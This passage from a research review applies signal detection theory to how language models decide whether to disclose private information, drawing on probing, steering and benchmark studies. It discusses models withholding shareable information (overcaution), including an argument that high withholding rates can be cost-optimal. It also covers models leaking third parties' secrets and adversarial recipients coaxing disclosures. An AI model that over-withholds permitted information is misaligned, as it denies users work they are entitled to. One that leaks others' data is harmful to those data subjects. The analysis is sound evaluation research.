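| Misplaced threshold | high | high | a new cut-off |

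Error rates can't show this distinction, because a model that shares everything has hit and false-alarm rates of 0 whichever row it belongs in.

A low probe AUC shows only that this kind of classifier found nothing, and a high one may reflect the wording of the cases. Villuri and colleagues asked a model whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Their probe reached an AUC of .962, but a probe trained without the premises still reached .817, because some false conclusions looked implausible on their own. When the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones in different roles, the probe without premises fell to .592, while the full probe still reached .915. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is available, and the model may not use it.

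### Probes for privacy norms

The most direct study of privacy is *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, by Wang, Xiong and Shu. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in each pair involve the same person and information but differ in the recipient and the transmission principle. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression with a consulting specialist in the first scenario and with friends at a dinner party in the second. They put each scenario in a prompt about whether the practice was acceptable and used a probe to classify the model's activations.

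In all four models tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best probe separated the two kinds of scenario perfectly. The scenarios were template sentences, which are an easy test because a phrase such as "dinner party" could reveal the label. But a probe trained only on these sentences also reached an AUC of up to .84 on a separate part of ConfAIde that the researchers hadn't written. That corresponds to a d′ of 1.41 (calculated here), well above chance but well below perfect.

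The researchers then tested behaviour with 200 role-play scenarios, half with a secret to keep and half with information the character could properly share. In one, the model plays Cameron, whose friend Alex has confided an eating disorder. At a team lunch, a colleague asks why Alex has been away so much. Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 42.5% of the 200 scenarios and followed the norm in the other 57.5%.

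Wang, Xiong and Shu call this difference a privacy awareness gap. The comparison is loose because the probe read activations from prompts that asked for a judgement, while the leaks came from prompts that asked for a reply in character. The distinction might have been less clear in the activations during the role-play. The study also doesn't report answer log-odds, so readers can't tell whether a faulty readout or a misplaced threshold caused the leaks.

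If leaks could occur only in the 100 scenarios with a secret, the error rates imply that the model leaked 85 of those secrets and made no mistakes in the other scenarios. With the log-linear correction, this gives a d′ of 1.56 and a c of 1.80 (both calculated here). These values would mean that the model discriminates moderately well but shares far too readily.

This reading may be wrong, since the study doesn't report the two halves separately. The published instructions tell the judge that the assistant should not reveal the information. If the judge received the same instructions for the legitimate scenarios, it counted proper disclosures as leaks, and a model that never disclosed anything would have scored perfectly.

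### Steering along three directions

Wang, Xiong and Shu also tried to close the gap with activation steering. They looked for a separate direction in the activations for each of three of the parameters of contextual integrity: information type, recipient and transmission principle. To find the recipient direction, for example, they took 100 situations, varied only the recipient, from a consulting specialist to a journalist, and identified the direction along which the activations varied most.

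A further test suggested that the model represents the three parameters separately. The part of the activations that best distinguished recipients identified the recipient almost perfectly, but it identified the information type and the transmission principle only about 20% of the time, which is chance for five categories.

While the model writes, steering adds all three directions to its activations in several layers:

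h′ = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)

The number α sets the strength. The added vector is the same for every scenario, whether or not there is a secret. If it were added only at the final layer, the log-odds would become

L′ = u · (h + αv) = L + α(u · v)

where v is the sum of the three directions. Every case would move by the same amount, so the criterion would change and discrimination could not. Steering in earlier layers can do more, because the later layers process the altered activations differently from case to case. Even so, a change in criterion is the first thing to expect from a fixed vector.

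The table shows the results on the 200 balanced scenarios at α = 1. The d′ and c values are this report's own calculations under the favourable reading, in which all leaks are in the secret-keeping half and all other failures are in the legitimate half.

| Steering | Leaked | Followed the norm | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 57.5% | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| One general privacy direction | 21.5% | 68.5% | 1.01 | 0.33 |
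| Three directions, if 5.0% leaked | 5.0% | 90.0% | 2.52 | 0.00 |
| Three directions, if 0.5% leaked | 0.5% | 90.0% | 3.04 | −0.65 |

The last two rows describe the same experiment, for which the paper gives two leak rates. The rate is 5.0% in the introduction and main results table, but 0.5% in the running text and two later tables. The reported reduction of 98.8% fits only 0.5%, since a fall from 42.5% to 5.0% would be an 88.2% reduction.

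On the favourable reading, steering along three directions improved discrimination whichever leak rate is right, while steering along one direction halved the leaks but made discrimination worse. But the researchers also tested the steered model on 200 ordinary instructions unrelated to privacy. At the same strength, its answers scored 1.00 out of 5, the lowest possible score, for helpfulness, coherence and relevance, compared with 4.58 to 4.89 without steering. It is hard to see how a model in that state could respond well in 90% of social situations, unless steering does much less damage there or the judge accepted poor replies as long as they kept the secret.

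ConfAIde's 270 confidentiality stories measure only leaks, so they can't show whether a model discriminates better. Llama-3.1-8B's leak rate on the stories fell from 24.1% to 0, and Mistral-7B's fell from 25.9% to 1.9%, but a model that wrote nonsense would also score 0. Only a balanced test like the 200 scenarios can show better discrimination. The method also didn't reliably reduce leaks, since Llama-2-7B's leak rate on the stories rose from 23.7% to 43.3%.

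In the stories, at α = 0.5, each direction alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's leak rate to more than 50%, but the three together cut it to 2.6%. The researchers conclude that the directions complement each other. A simpler explanation is that three nearly independent directions of equal length add up to a push about 1.7 times as strong as one. At this strength, the model's helpfulness on ordinary instructions had fallen to 1.04, so it may have leaked less because it was no longer answering properly.

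### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what looks like hidden knowledge in a model is a threshold problem. Their clearest case is Qwen3-0.6B, which judged 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half containing a single error. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, but a probe on its activations had an AUC of .964.

The model's own log-odds had an AUC of .887, so they ranked most valid conclusions above most invalid ones. But all 1,200 values were on the "yes" side of the cut-off, on average 4.6 standard deviations from it. The researchers fitted a new cut-off on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the test and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the cut-off at the median worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions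 were valid.

Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The average log-odds moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of the cut-off, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC hardly changed (.880 to .893), so the examples had mainly corrected the threshold. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy also depended closely on how far the log-odds were from the cut-off.

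A new cut-off doesn't always help. When Qwen3-4B, a larger version of the model, had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no", its log-odds had an AUC as low as .03, which means they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. In another task, Qwen3-0.6B had to work out where an ant ended up after a series of moves. On long paths, the AUC was .54 for the log-odds and .58 for the probe, so there was little knowledge to recover.

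A cut-off fitted for one prompt also worked less well for another. If privacy decisions behave the same way, developers would have to refit the cut-off whenever they changed the wording. These tests show that a threshold can hide good discrimination, but they all used synthetic logic or movement problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't establish that this happens for privacy.

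### A readout that points the wrong way

Laubrock replies that a threshold can't explain a d′ below zero. Changing the threshold changes how many cases get each answer, but not the order in which the cases are ranked. If human texts receive higher log-odds for "written by AI" than AI texts do, every threshold gives a result at or below chance.

He found this pattern repeatedly in his tests with German texts. Probes separated human from AI texts with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 2.66 for newspaper articles. The models' own answers were often near zero or negative. After post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper articles. (All d′ values in this part are his, calculated from the AUC.)

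Post-training generally made the answers worse. The post-trained model had a lower d′ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons with the same prompt, and the average change in d′ over six model families was −0.34.

Post-training had the opposite effect on another judgement. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes could decode the answer perfectly in every base model, but the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus had d′ values of only 0.80 and −0.88 in their answers. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could measure.

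Laubrock trained a further probe on simple statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models, it separated true from false statements but with the labels reversed. This suggests the earlier problem arose because the learned direction tracked whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the word "not".

To find where post-training had made the difference, he copied activations from one version of a model into the other while they processed the same prompt. For the authorship of textbook summaries, copying activations at the text had no effect in layers from about the middle of the network onwards, but copying those at the question and answer cue after the text carried over the difference between the versions. In earlier layers, the activations at the text also contributed in one of the two models. Post-training had therefore mainly changed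 how the models used their representations of the text. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern for harmful requests. Harmless fine-tuning made models refuse these requests less, but their harmfulness remained easy to detect in the activations at the request.

A model can have a negative d′ without recognising the right answer and reversing it, because a fixed rule that works well on one kind of text can do worse than chance on another. For example, a probe trained on newspaper articles separated the chat messages the wrong way round, because features that marked AI writing in the news marked human writing in the chats.

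Laubrock produced this effect deliberately by adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. The table compares the result with fine-tuning on the same data without them:

| Test texts | d′ without the news labels | d′ with them |
|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper articles from another source | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
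| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 |

Probes could still identify who wrote the chats about as well as before the training, so the training had not removed that information. Instead, the model had learned to rely on cues that were misleading in chats. Privacy training carries the same risk when nearly all the diagnoses in it are protected.

Both explanations can apply to the same model. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus ranked the negated statements poorly and also answered "false" almost every time. For any privacy decision that a probe can decode, the AUC of the log-odds shows whether a new cut-off could help.

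### From judging to writing

Answers to direct questions often overstate how well a model will protect privacy. *PrivacyLens* (2024) asked models 1,479 questions about whether particular disclosures were acceptable, then had them act as agents in the same kinds of situation. In one case, the agent's final message mentions the user's lunch with a recruiter. GPT-4 did well on the questions but leaked in 25.68% of the agent cases, even with a prompt that stressed privacy.

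All of these cases involve something to protect, so the gap is a difference between two hit rates. GPT-4o had a similar gap in the work on PrivacyChecker, where its z-transformed hit rate was 1.62 lower when it acted than when it judged. Either a threshold shift of 1.62 or an equal fall in d′ would explain that whole gap.

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) comes closest to separating what models represent from what they act on. It studies assistants that remember a user's preferences and have to decide which ones suit the current task. Not all of these preferences are private, but using one in the wrong setting can reveal personal details to people the user never meant to tell. Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences in a test called BenchPreS when it only had to label them, but when it wrote the response, its average score for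 including them was 9.44 out of 10.

The models still represented this knowledge while writing. Probes trained on activations from the labelling task also worked on activations from the writing task, with AUCs between .8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. The researchers then asked models to label the preferences and write a response in one go. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, more errors came from following wrong labels than from ignoring right ones, so most errors arose before the models began to write the response.

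The next table shows how the labels in BenchPreS changed when the model also had to write a response. Jang and colleagues define a hit as using a suitable preference. The rates in the table instead follow this report's convention, in which a hit is withholding an unsuitable preference. The d′ and c values are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Unsuitable, withheld | Suitable, withheld | d′ | c |
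|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% → 66% | 5% → 1% | 2.45 → 2.74 | 0.42 → 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% → 77% | 4% → 8% | 3.09 → 2.14 | 0.20 → 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% → 90% | 12% → 36% | 3.50 → 1.64 | −0.58 → −0.46 |

Ministral's only change was a stronger bias toward sharing. Qwen and Gemma seem to have lost discrimination, which doesn't fit the study's conclusion that bias is the cause. However, the two prompts differed in wording as well as task.

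To remove that difference, the researchers used matched prompts and measured log-odds. All the prompts asked for the labels in the same words. One asked for nothing else, another also asked for a personalised response, and a control also asked for the fixed phrase "Task completed." The models never wrote the response or the phrase, so any effect had to come from the instruction alone.

Asking for a response moved the log-odds towards using the preferences in all 12 combinations, by 0.30 to 5.17. The control moved the log-odds by at most 0.19 in that direction. The AUC changed by at most 0.07, and in 11 of the 12 combinations any fall was within the study's margin for noise.

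That is good evidence for a shift in bias, but it doesn't rule out some loss of discrimination. The AUC fell in 9 of the 12 combinations, and the margins for noise were as wide as .122. Small changes also matter when the AUC is high. A fall from .98 to .94 would lower d′ from 2.90 to 2.20.

The researchers then estimated the average shift on a separate set of cases and subtracted it from the log-odds before the model chose each label. In BenchPreS, this raised the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral-3-8B rejected from 15% to 71%, but models generally rejected more of the suitable ones too. The effect on written responses was smaller. In another test, the same model's score for including unsuitable preferences fell from 5.37 to 4.94, while its score for including suitable ones rose from 6.51 to 6.81.

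Making the decision in a separate step worked much better in BenchPreS. The model labelled the preferences in one call and received its own labels in the next, when it wrote the response. Scores for including unsuitable preferences fell from above 9 in all four models when they wrote directly to between 1.06 and 3.32. Scores for including suitable preferences rose in three models and stayed level in the fourth. A stricter threshold alone would have lowered both scores. PrivacyChecker keeps both steps in a single prompt, where the instruction to write could still bias the judgement.

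Giving another model, GPT-OSS-20B, more room to reason before it answered did not have the same effect. Its score for unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS stayed at about 8.

### Steering that depends on the case

If a fixed vector mainly moves the threshold, steering has to vary with the case to improve discrimination. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind for models that identify where a photograph was taken. An exact answer is fine for a famous landmark but may expose someone if the picture shows a private home. Human annotators had assigned each image one of three levels of detail: at most a continent or region, a country or city, or an exact place.

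Probes predicted the right level, out of three, more accurately than the models' responses did. For Llama-3.2-11B, a probe was right for 58.4% of images, compared with 38.7% for the responses. The probe was still wrong for 41.6% of images, so part of the problem may be that the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

The method has two steps. Before the model answers, a *router* projects its activations onto a single direction that runs from "reveal little" to "reveal the exact place", and two cut-offs turn the result into one of the levels. Steering then adds a vector that makes the answer vaguer at the most restrictive level, or one that makes it more precise at the most permissive level. It adds nothing at the middle level.

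The next table shows how often each model revealed too much or too little. "Fixed steering" pushes every answer towards saying less.

| Model | No intervention: too much / too little | Privacy prompt | Fixed steering | Steering by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.0% / 37.0% | 18.1% / 42.4% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 16.9% / 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.6% / 9.1% | 41.7% / 9.5% | 34.7% / 15.3% | 30.7% / 10.8% |
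| Llama-3.2-11B | 40.7% / 20.6% | 23.9% / 40.7% | 24.7% / 30.9% | 28.0% / 17.7% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% / 40.8% | 17.4% / 45.0% | 19.2% / 42.7% | 18.8% / 27.1% |

In all four models, the privacy prompt and fixed steering reduced one type of error, disclosing too much or too little, and increased the other, as a change in threshold would. The tradeoff is clearest in Llama-3.2-11B, where the prompt nearly halved excessive disclosures but doubled the share of answers that revealed too little. Steering by case reduced both errors in three models, which a threshold shift can't do. In Qwen3.5-4B, the fourth, excessive disclosure fell by 12.9 points and insufficient disclosure rose by 1.7. These rates don't convert directly into d′ because the three disclosure levels don't fit the two-by-two table of signal detection theory.

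The router learned from 717 labelled images, so some of the improvement reflects human judgements that the original model never received. The router chose the right level for only 56% to 65% of the test images. When Chen and colleagues gave the steering step the correct level every time, Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 65.4%, but the model still gave the wrong amount of detail in about a third of its answers.

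This method left the models usable, unlike the steering along three privacy directions. Their scores on general tests of image understanding fell by less than 3 points in 11 of 12 comparisons and by 4.29 points in the other.

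## Disputed norms and the choice of a threshold

To calculate d′, an evaluator has to label every item as protected or shareable. People often disagree about these labels, and some critics argue that the usual ways of choosing them don't identify privacy norms at all. In that case, d′ would only measure how well a model agrees with whoever supplied the labels. And even a d′ based on perfect labels leaves open how cautious a model should be, which depends on how common protected items are and how much harm each error does. (Unless a sentence credits them to a study, the values of d′ and c below are calculations made here.)

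### Laws and preferences as stand-ins for norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu assessed nine benchmarks and methods that apply contextual integrity to language models, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, against four tenets of the theory. Seven of the nine specify all five parameters, but only CI-Bench treats privacy as appropriate flow. The others measure leaks of sensitive data, unnecessary disclosure or breaches of regulations. None satisfies the other two tenets, which require judging flows by privacy norms and establishing whether those norms are legitimate.

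The main criticism is that these studies treat laws or survey answers as norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Survey answers can make a legitimate practice look like a violation, because a norm can serve the public good even if many people dislike it. For example, US doctors have to report certain diseases to the authorities, which patients may consider a breach of confidentiality even though it supports public health.

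This objection matters for d′ because such errors are systematic. Suppose a doctor's assistant reports an infection as the rules require, but the test's crowdworkers labelled that disclosure inappropriate. The test would count the report as a leak, and a model that understood medical norms better would get a lower d′.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu ask researchers to claim less for the existing work, though they don't consider it obsolete. The same advice applies to d′. A test can support the claim that a model separates what most crowdworkers would withhold from what they would share, but the claim that it understands privacy norms needs a further argument that the crowdworkers were right.

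Researchers can also study a model without deciding which answers are right. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, asked models to rate thousands of data flows from smart devices. They varied the wording and the order of the answer options, and kept only the flows that got consistent ratings. GPT-4o-mini accepted many flows but consistently rejected sharing data for advertising or storing it indefinitely. This method describes a model's leanings, but d′ can't be calculated because hits and false alarms can't be identified without labels.

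### What disagreement does to d′

Pairs of annotators in *PrivacyAlign* agreed on whether a response leaked in 78.4% of cases, as Tamber and colleagues report. Cohen's κ, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, was .558. If both annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, at a rate *e*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = .784

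The solution is an error rate of about 12.3% each.

Suppose one such annotator labels a test with equal numbers of protected and shareable items, and a model makes every decision correctly. The model will appear to leak 12.3% of the protected items and withhold 12.3% of the shareable ones, because those items are mislabeled. Its measured d′ will be 2 × z(.877), or 2.32, although its true d′ is infinite.

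Label errors also shrink the measured differences between ordinary models. Two models with true d′ values of 2 and 3 and neutral criteria would score 1.39 and 1.88 on this test. The measured gap is about half the true one, and detecting it would take nearly three times as many items.

The measured criterion can be wrong too. If only one item in five is truly protected, a large share of the items labeled "protected" will be mislabeled. The perfect model would then seem to leak 36% of protected items and withhold 3% of shareable ones, which gives a c of 0.73 and makes the model look far too ready to share.

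These figures are illustrative, because the annotators labelled whole responses rather than single items, and their errors may not be independent. If they shared misconceptions, they would agree more often than independent annotators of the same accuracy, and the true ceiling would be lower. If they held different norms, their disagreements would not be errors, but the ceiling would still apply to any model that gives everyone the same answer.

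Agreement on omissions was similar at 75.8%, but κ was only .120. Annotators marked omissions in 16.5% of responses, and two people who marked that many at random would agree 72.4% of the time. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low κ largely to this base rate, which explains the number but doesn't make the marks more informative. Under the same assumption of equal and independent errors, only about 3% of responses would truly omit something, and more than four in five omission marks would be mistaken. The marks are probably more accurate than that, because the annotators couldn't see the emails and tool results and so would have missed omissions more often than they invented them. Even so, a false-alarm rate based on one annotator's omission marks would mean very little.

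### People who draw the line in different places

Some disagreement comes from real differences between people. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 169 people scenarios in which someone passes on private information, such as a coach telling a close friend about an athlete's medical issue. Each scenario came with nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. Participants took the position of the sender, the subject or the recipient and marked each version as comfortable or not.

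All 60 scenarios came from PrivacyLens, which classifies the disclosures as violations of privacy norms. Participants nevertheless accepted 49.89% of the messages. They accepted 73.76% of the vaguest, anonymous versions and 29.21% of the most detailed versions that named the person.

Two people judging the same scenario from the same position agreed on 59% of the versions. If they had ignored the scenario and followed the average acceptance rate for each type of message, they would have agreed on about 54%, so a shared sense of what suits the particular situation added only about 5 percentage points. At 59% agreement, the formula gives an "error" rate of 29% per person and a ceiling on d′ of 1.12. This is a pessimistic case because the nine versions were designed to locate each person's boundary, and many of them fall close to it. People would surely agree more on clearer cases, such as whether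 a manager should learn of a heart condition.

Part of this variation resembles a difference in criterion. Around 80% of the participants' sets of answers followed the expected order, in which acceptance never rises as the message becomes more detailed or more identifying. Most people thus ranked the messages similarly but stopped accepting them at different points.

But a personal threshold explains only some of the variation. The same person's answers in two different scenarios matched on just 64% of the versions. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 predict people's answers, it was right 61.9% of the time with no information about the person. Its accuracy rose to 65.9% when it saw only the person's yes-or-no answers from six earlier scenarios, which reveal little except how readily the person accepts disclosure, and to 72.5% when it also saw what those scenarios and messages were about.

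### Ways to score a disputed item

If three annotators each erred independently 12.3% of the time, their majority label would be wrong only 4.2% of the time, and using it would raise the ceiling on d′ to about 3.5. Real majorities may be less accurate. Tamber and colleagues compared the majority leak labels for 60 responses with their own carefully checked labels and found a κ of .62. It should have been about .9 if the researchers' labels were perfect and the annotators' errors independent. The annotators may have shared some mistakes, or the researchers' labels may have been one more opinion. Majority labels also hide reasonable expectations held by a minority, and Tamber and colleagues warn that norms may be "pluralistic, not just noisy".

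Graded labels preserve disagreement among annotators. If 60% of them consider an item protected, withholding it counts as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm. But no model can then get a perfect score, and the label is the same whether everyone found the item borderline or two groups held firm and opposite views.

Another option is to score the model against each user's own preferences. Without any history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a d′ of about 0.52 at predicting which messages a *CIDER* participant would reject. With a history of six earlier scenarios, its d′ rose to 1.16 and its criterion stayed close to 0. (These values combine the study's error rates for the nine versions.) The history therefore improved discrimination instead of just making the model more or less cautious.

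Models can still give general norms too much weight. In the coach scenario, GPT-5.4 predicted that one participant would reject all nine messages because of the coach's duty of confidentiality, but the participant had accepted them all.

Guo and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4's personal predictions were closer to people's answers than the average of other participants' answers was in 67.9% of cases. This comparison favours the personal predictions, because a majority vote would have been a stronger baseline than an average. If 70% of people accept a message, predicting "0.7" is wrong by 0.42 on average, while predicting "yes" is wrong by only 0.30.

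Using personal labels doesn't resolve the original objection, because people can be comfortable with a disclosure that is inappropriate. A coach who is happy to discuss an athlete's injury may still be breaking a confidence. The data also come from a single session, so they can't show whether people would give the same answers a month later.

An evaluator could instead calculate d′ only from items that nearly everyone labels the same way, and report separately how often the model withholds the contested ones. This is the most transparent solution, but it makes the test easier. In *CIDER*, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 75.9% in the scenarios with the most agreement and 69.1% in those with the least. The evaluator therefore has to report the share of items left out alongside d′, and cannot use this d′ to decide what the model should do with those items.

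Yi and colleagues labelled their own cases independently and disagreed less about the inappropriate disclosures than about the appropriate ones. If this holds generally, tests will exaggerate overcaution. With 5% of "protected" labels and 20% of "shareable" labels wrong, a perfect model would have a measured d′ of 2.49 and a c of −0.40, and would appear overcautious only because of the label errors. Describing cases more fully, for example by stating whether a coworker handles the client's account, would settle some disputes and remove some of these errors, but it can't settle a disagreement between people who know all the facts.

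### Where the threshold should sit

Even if the labels are good enough, there is no single correct threshold for a given d′. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) emphasise in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* that a criterion can be optimal only for a stated goal. Here the goal is to minimise the total harm from leaks and overcaution.

Let *x* be an item's position on the "should be withheld" scale, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. Withholding the item has an expected cost of P(shareable | *x*) times the cost of overcaution. Sharing it has an expected cost of P(protected | *x*) times the cost of a leak. The model should withhold the item when sharing has the higher expected cost. By Bayes' rule, this happens when *x* is more likely to come from a protected item than from a shareable one by a factor of at least

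β* = [P(shareable) / P(protected)] × [cost of overcaution / cost of a leak]

With normal distributions of equal spread, the logarithm of that likelihood ratio is d′ · *x*. The best criterion is therefore

c* = ln β* / d′

The best criterion lies where the two distributions cross after each is scaled by its frequency and its reward. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses this general condition to judge how well animals set their criteria. Maniscalco and colleagues derive the version in which both errors are weighted equally, so only the base rates matter. The formula for the reward weights in privacy training was the special case without base rates, because that reward averages the two error rates separately.

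If an assistant has a d′ of 1.6, one item in five is protected, and a leak is ten times as bad as withholding a shareable item, then β* is 4 × 1/10, or 0.4, and c* is ln(0.4)/1.6, or −0.57. At this threshold, the assistant leaks 8.5% of protected items and withholds 41% of shareable ones.

With this d′ and these costs, the threshold that produces an overcaution rate of 41% does less harm than any other, so the high rate doesn't mean the assistant is badly designed. Per 100 items, the assistant leaks 1.7 and withholds 32.8 shareable ones, for a total cost of 49.8 (counting each withheld shareable item as 1). A neutral criterion would raise the total to 59.3.

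Better discrimination reduces both errors. If d′ rises to 2.5, c* moves to −0.37, the leak rate falls to 5.3%, and the overcaution rate falls to 19%. The total cost drops to 25.7, about half its previous value. The best threshold is also less extreme, because a model that distinguishes the items better doesn't have to withhold as many doubtful ones.

The formula uses average costs, but the same error can vary widely in cost. A leaked diagnosis may pass unnoticed or end a career. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, point out that signal detection research usually ignores this variation, which economists study as risk. A user who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome could reasonably want a lower threshold than c*.

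Instructions don't always move a model towards the chosen threshold. Yi and colleagues told models to share as much as possible while respecting privacy. In four of six tests, the models withheld more of the shareable information than they did with a neutral question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's withholding rate rose from 24.8% to 46.3% on the cases based on ConfAIde.

### When protected items are rare

Many tests contain equal numbers of protected and shareable items, or select scenarios in which models tend to leak. Protected items may be much rarer in everyday use. The next table shows the effect of this difference on the assistant with a d′ of 1.6 when a leak is weighted ten times as heavily as overcaution. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors per 1,000 items.

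| Protected items | c* | Leaks | Overcaution | Cost at c* | Cost at the threshold for a balanced test | Cost of sharing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −1.44 | 1.3% | 74% | 432 | 432 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 5 | −0.57 | 8.5% | 41% | 498 | 616 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.99 | 58% | 3.6% | 151 | 726 | 200 |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are protected and a leak is ten times as bad as withholding a shareable item. The threshold tuned on a balanced test is then worse than no privacy protection, because although it prevents nearly every leak, it also withholds 724 of the 980 shareable items. The assistant should withhold an item only if the chance that it is protected exceeds 1 in 11, and when protected items are this rare, even an item that looks fairly suspicious is probably harmless.

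The best threshold in the last row lets through 58% of the protected items, which few people would accept for medical records. The problem is the assumed costs. If a leak were 500 times as costly as overcaution, c* would be −1.45, almost the same as in the first row. Base rates and costs can offset each other, so a developer needs to estimate both. A balanced test can still provide an estimate of d′, but its best threshold doesn't apply at other base rates.

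Extreme thresholds also depend heavily on the shape of the distributions. Slopes found in other tasks suggest that protected items may be more spread out than shareable ones, in which case c* is only an approximation. Developers can avoid assuming a shape by calculating the total harm from leakage and overcaution at each point on a measured ROC curve and choosing the point where it is lowest.

### Recipients who try to find out

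The recipients discussed so far have been passive, but a landlord negotiating with a renter's assistant has a reason to discover the renter's maximum budget and will read every reply for clues. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation by having a second language model play the other party. From the conversation alone, it tries to reconstruct the user's private facts, and a judge scores how much of each fact it recovered. In one such negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed a renter's budget and lease constraints.

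A more capable recipient lowers d′ even if the assistant's messages stay the same. If an assistant withholds 10% of shareable items and an ordinary recipient learns 10% of the protected ones, d′ is 2.56. If a determined recipient can infer 30% of the protected items from the same messages, d′ is 1.81. Repeated attempts also help the recipient. When Huang and colleagues combined four runs of the same opponent at different temperatures, the combined runs recovered 26% to 39% more facts than any single run.

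The recipient can also choose what to ask. A landlord who says that the application form requires a maximum rent makes a protected item look shareable, which moves the two distributions closer together. If such pressure halved the first assistant's d′ from 1.6 to 0.8, c* would fall from −0.57 to −1.15. With caution as its only defence, the assistant would then leak 6% of protected items but withhold 77% of shareable ones.

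Training against an opponent can recover some of the lost discrimination. Huang and colleagues rewarded models for progress on the task and penalised them for facts the opponent could reconstruct. Llama-3.1-8B's leakage score fell from 37.0% to 5.6%, while its average usefulness score rose from 58.1% to 62.8%. These scores don't convert into d′, but a stricter threshold alone should have made the model less useful. More than 80% of the reduction in leakage remained when a different model played the opponent. Leakage was 22.6 points higher when Qwen3-4B was trained without the opponent and a judge only checked replies against a list of secrets.

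### Who should set the costs

Developers already decide how heavily to weigh leakage against overcaution, often without describing it that way. In the reward used by Huang and colleagues, usefulness runs from 0 to 1, and the penalty for leaks is half the weighted share of private facts that the opponent recovers. The most serious facts count three times as much as the least serious. A reply that completes the task but leaks every private fact scores 0.5, while one that leaks nothing and achieves nothing scores 0. Leaking everything therefore lowers the score half as much as failing the task. These weights may be sensible for a negotiation, but they would be strange for a hospital.

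Users know best how much a delay or a disclosure would harm them, and *CIDER* suggests that one setting won't suit everyone. But much of the information in a user's inbox concerns other people. When an assistant reveals Kate's health concerns to her colleagues, the user who wanted a complete summary loses little. Kate, the data subject, bears the harm but can't adjust the assistant's settings.

The law gives people in Kate's position some protection, but it can also require disclosure. A visa applicant, for example, may have to declare earlier refusals. Huang and colleagues give such duties precedence over the user's interests, and they excluded these cases from their benchmark. A legal duty is better treated as a fixed label than as a cost, because the assistant should disclose the earlier refusal whatever its threshold. But many disclosures that nobody would consider appropriate are legal,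 so the law can't supply all the labels or costs.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend settling norms through deliberation among researchers, government and industry. The groups they give as examples are all experts, but the people whose information is at stake would also need a voice. The theory's procedure for judging a new practice starts by identifying who gains and who loses from it, and setting the costs requires the same information.

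A reasonable division of responsibility would let the law fix the labels it clearly determines. Developers would consult the people affected and set a minimum weight for leaks of other people's information, and users could choose the weight for leaks of their own. Someone who is open about their heart condition could tell the assistant to mention it freely, without making the assistant more likely to mention Kate's illness.
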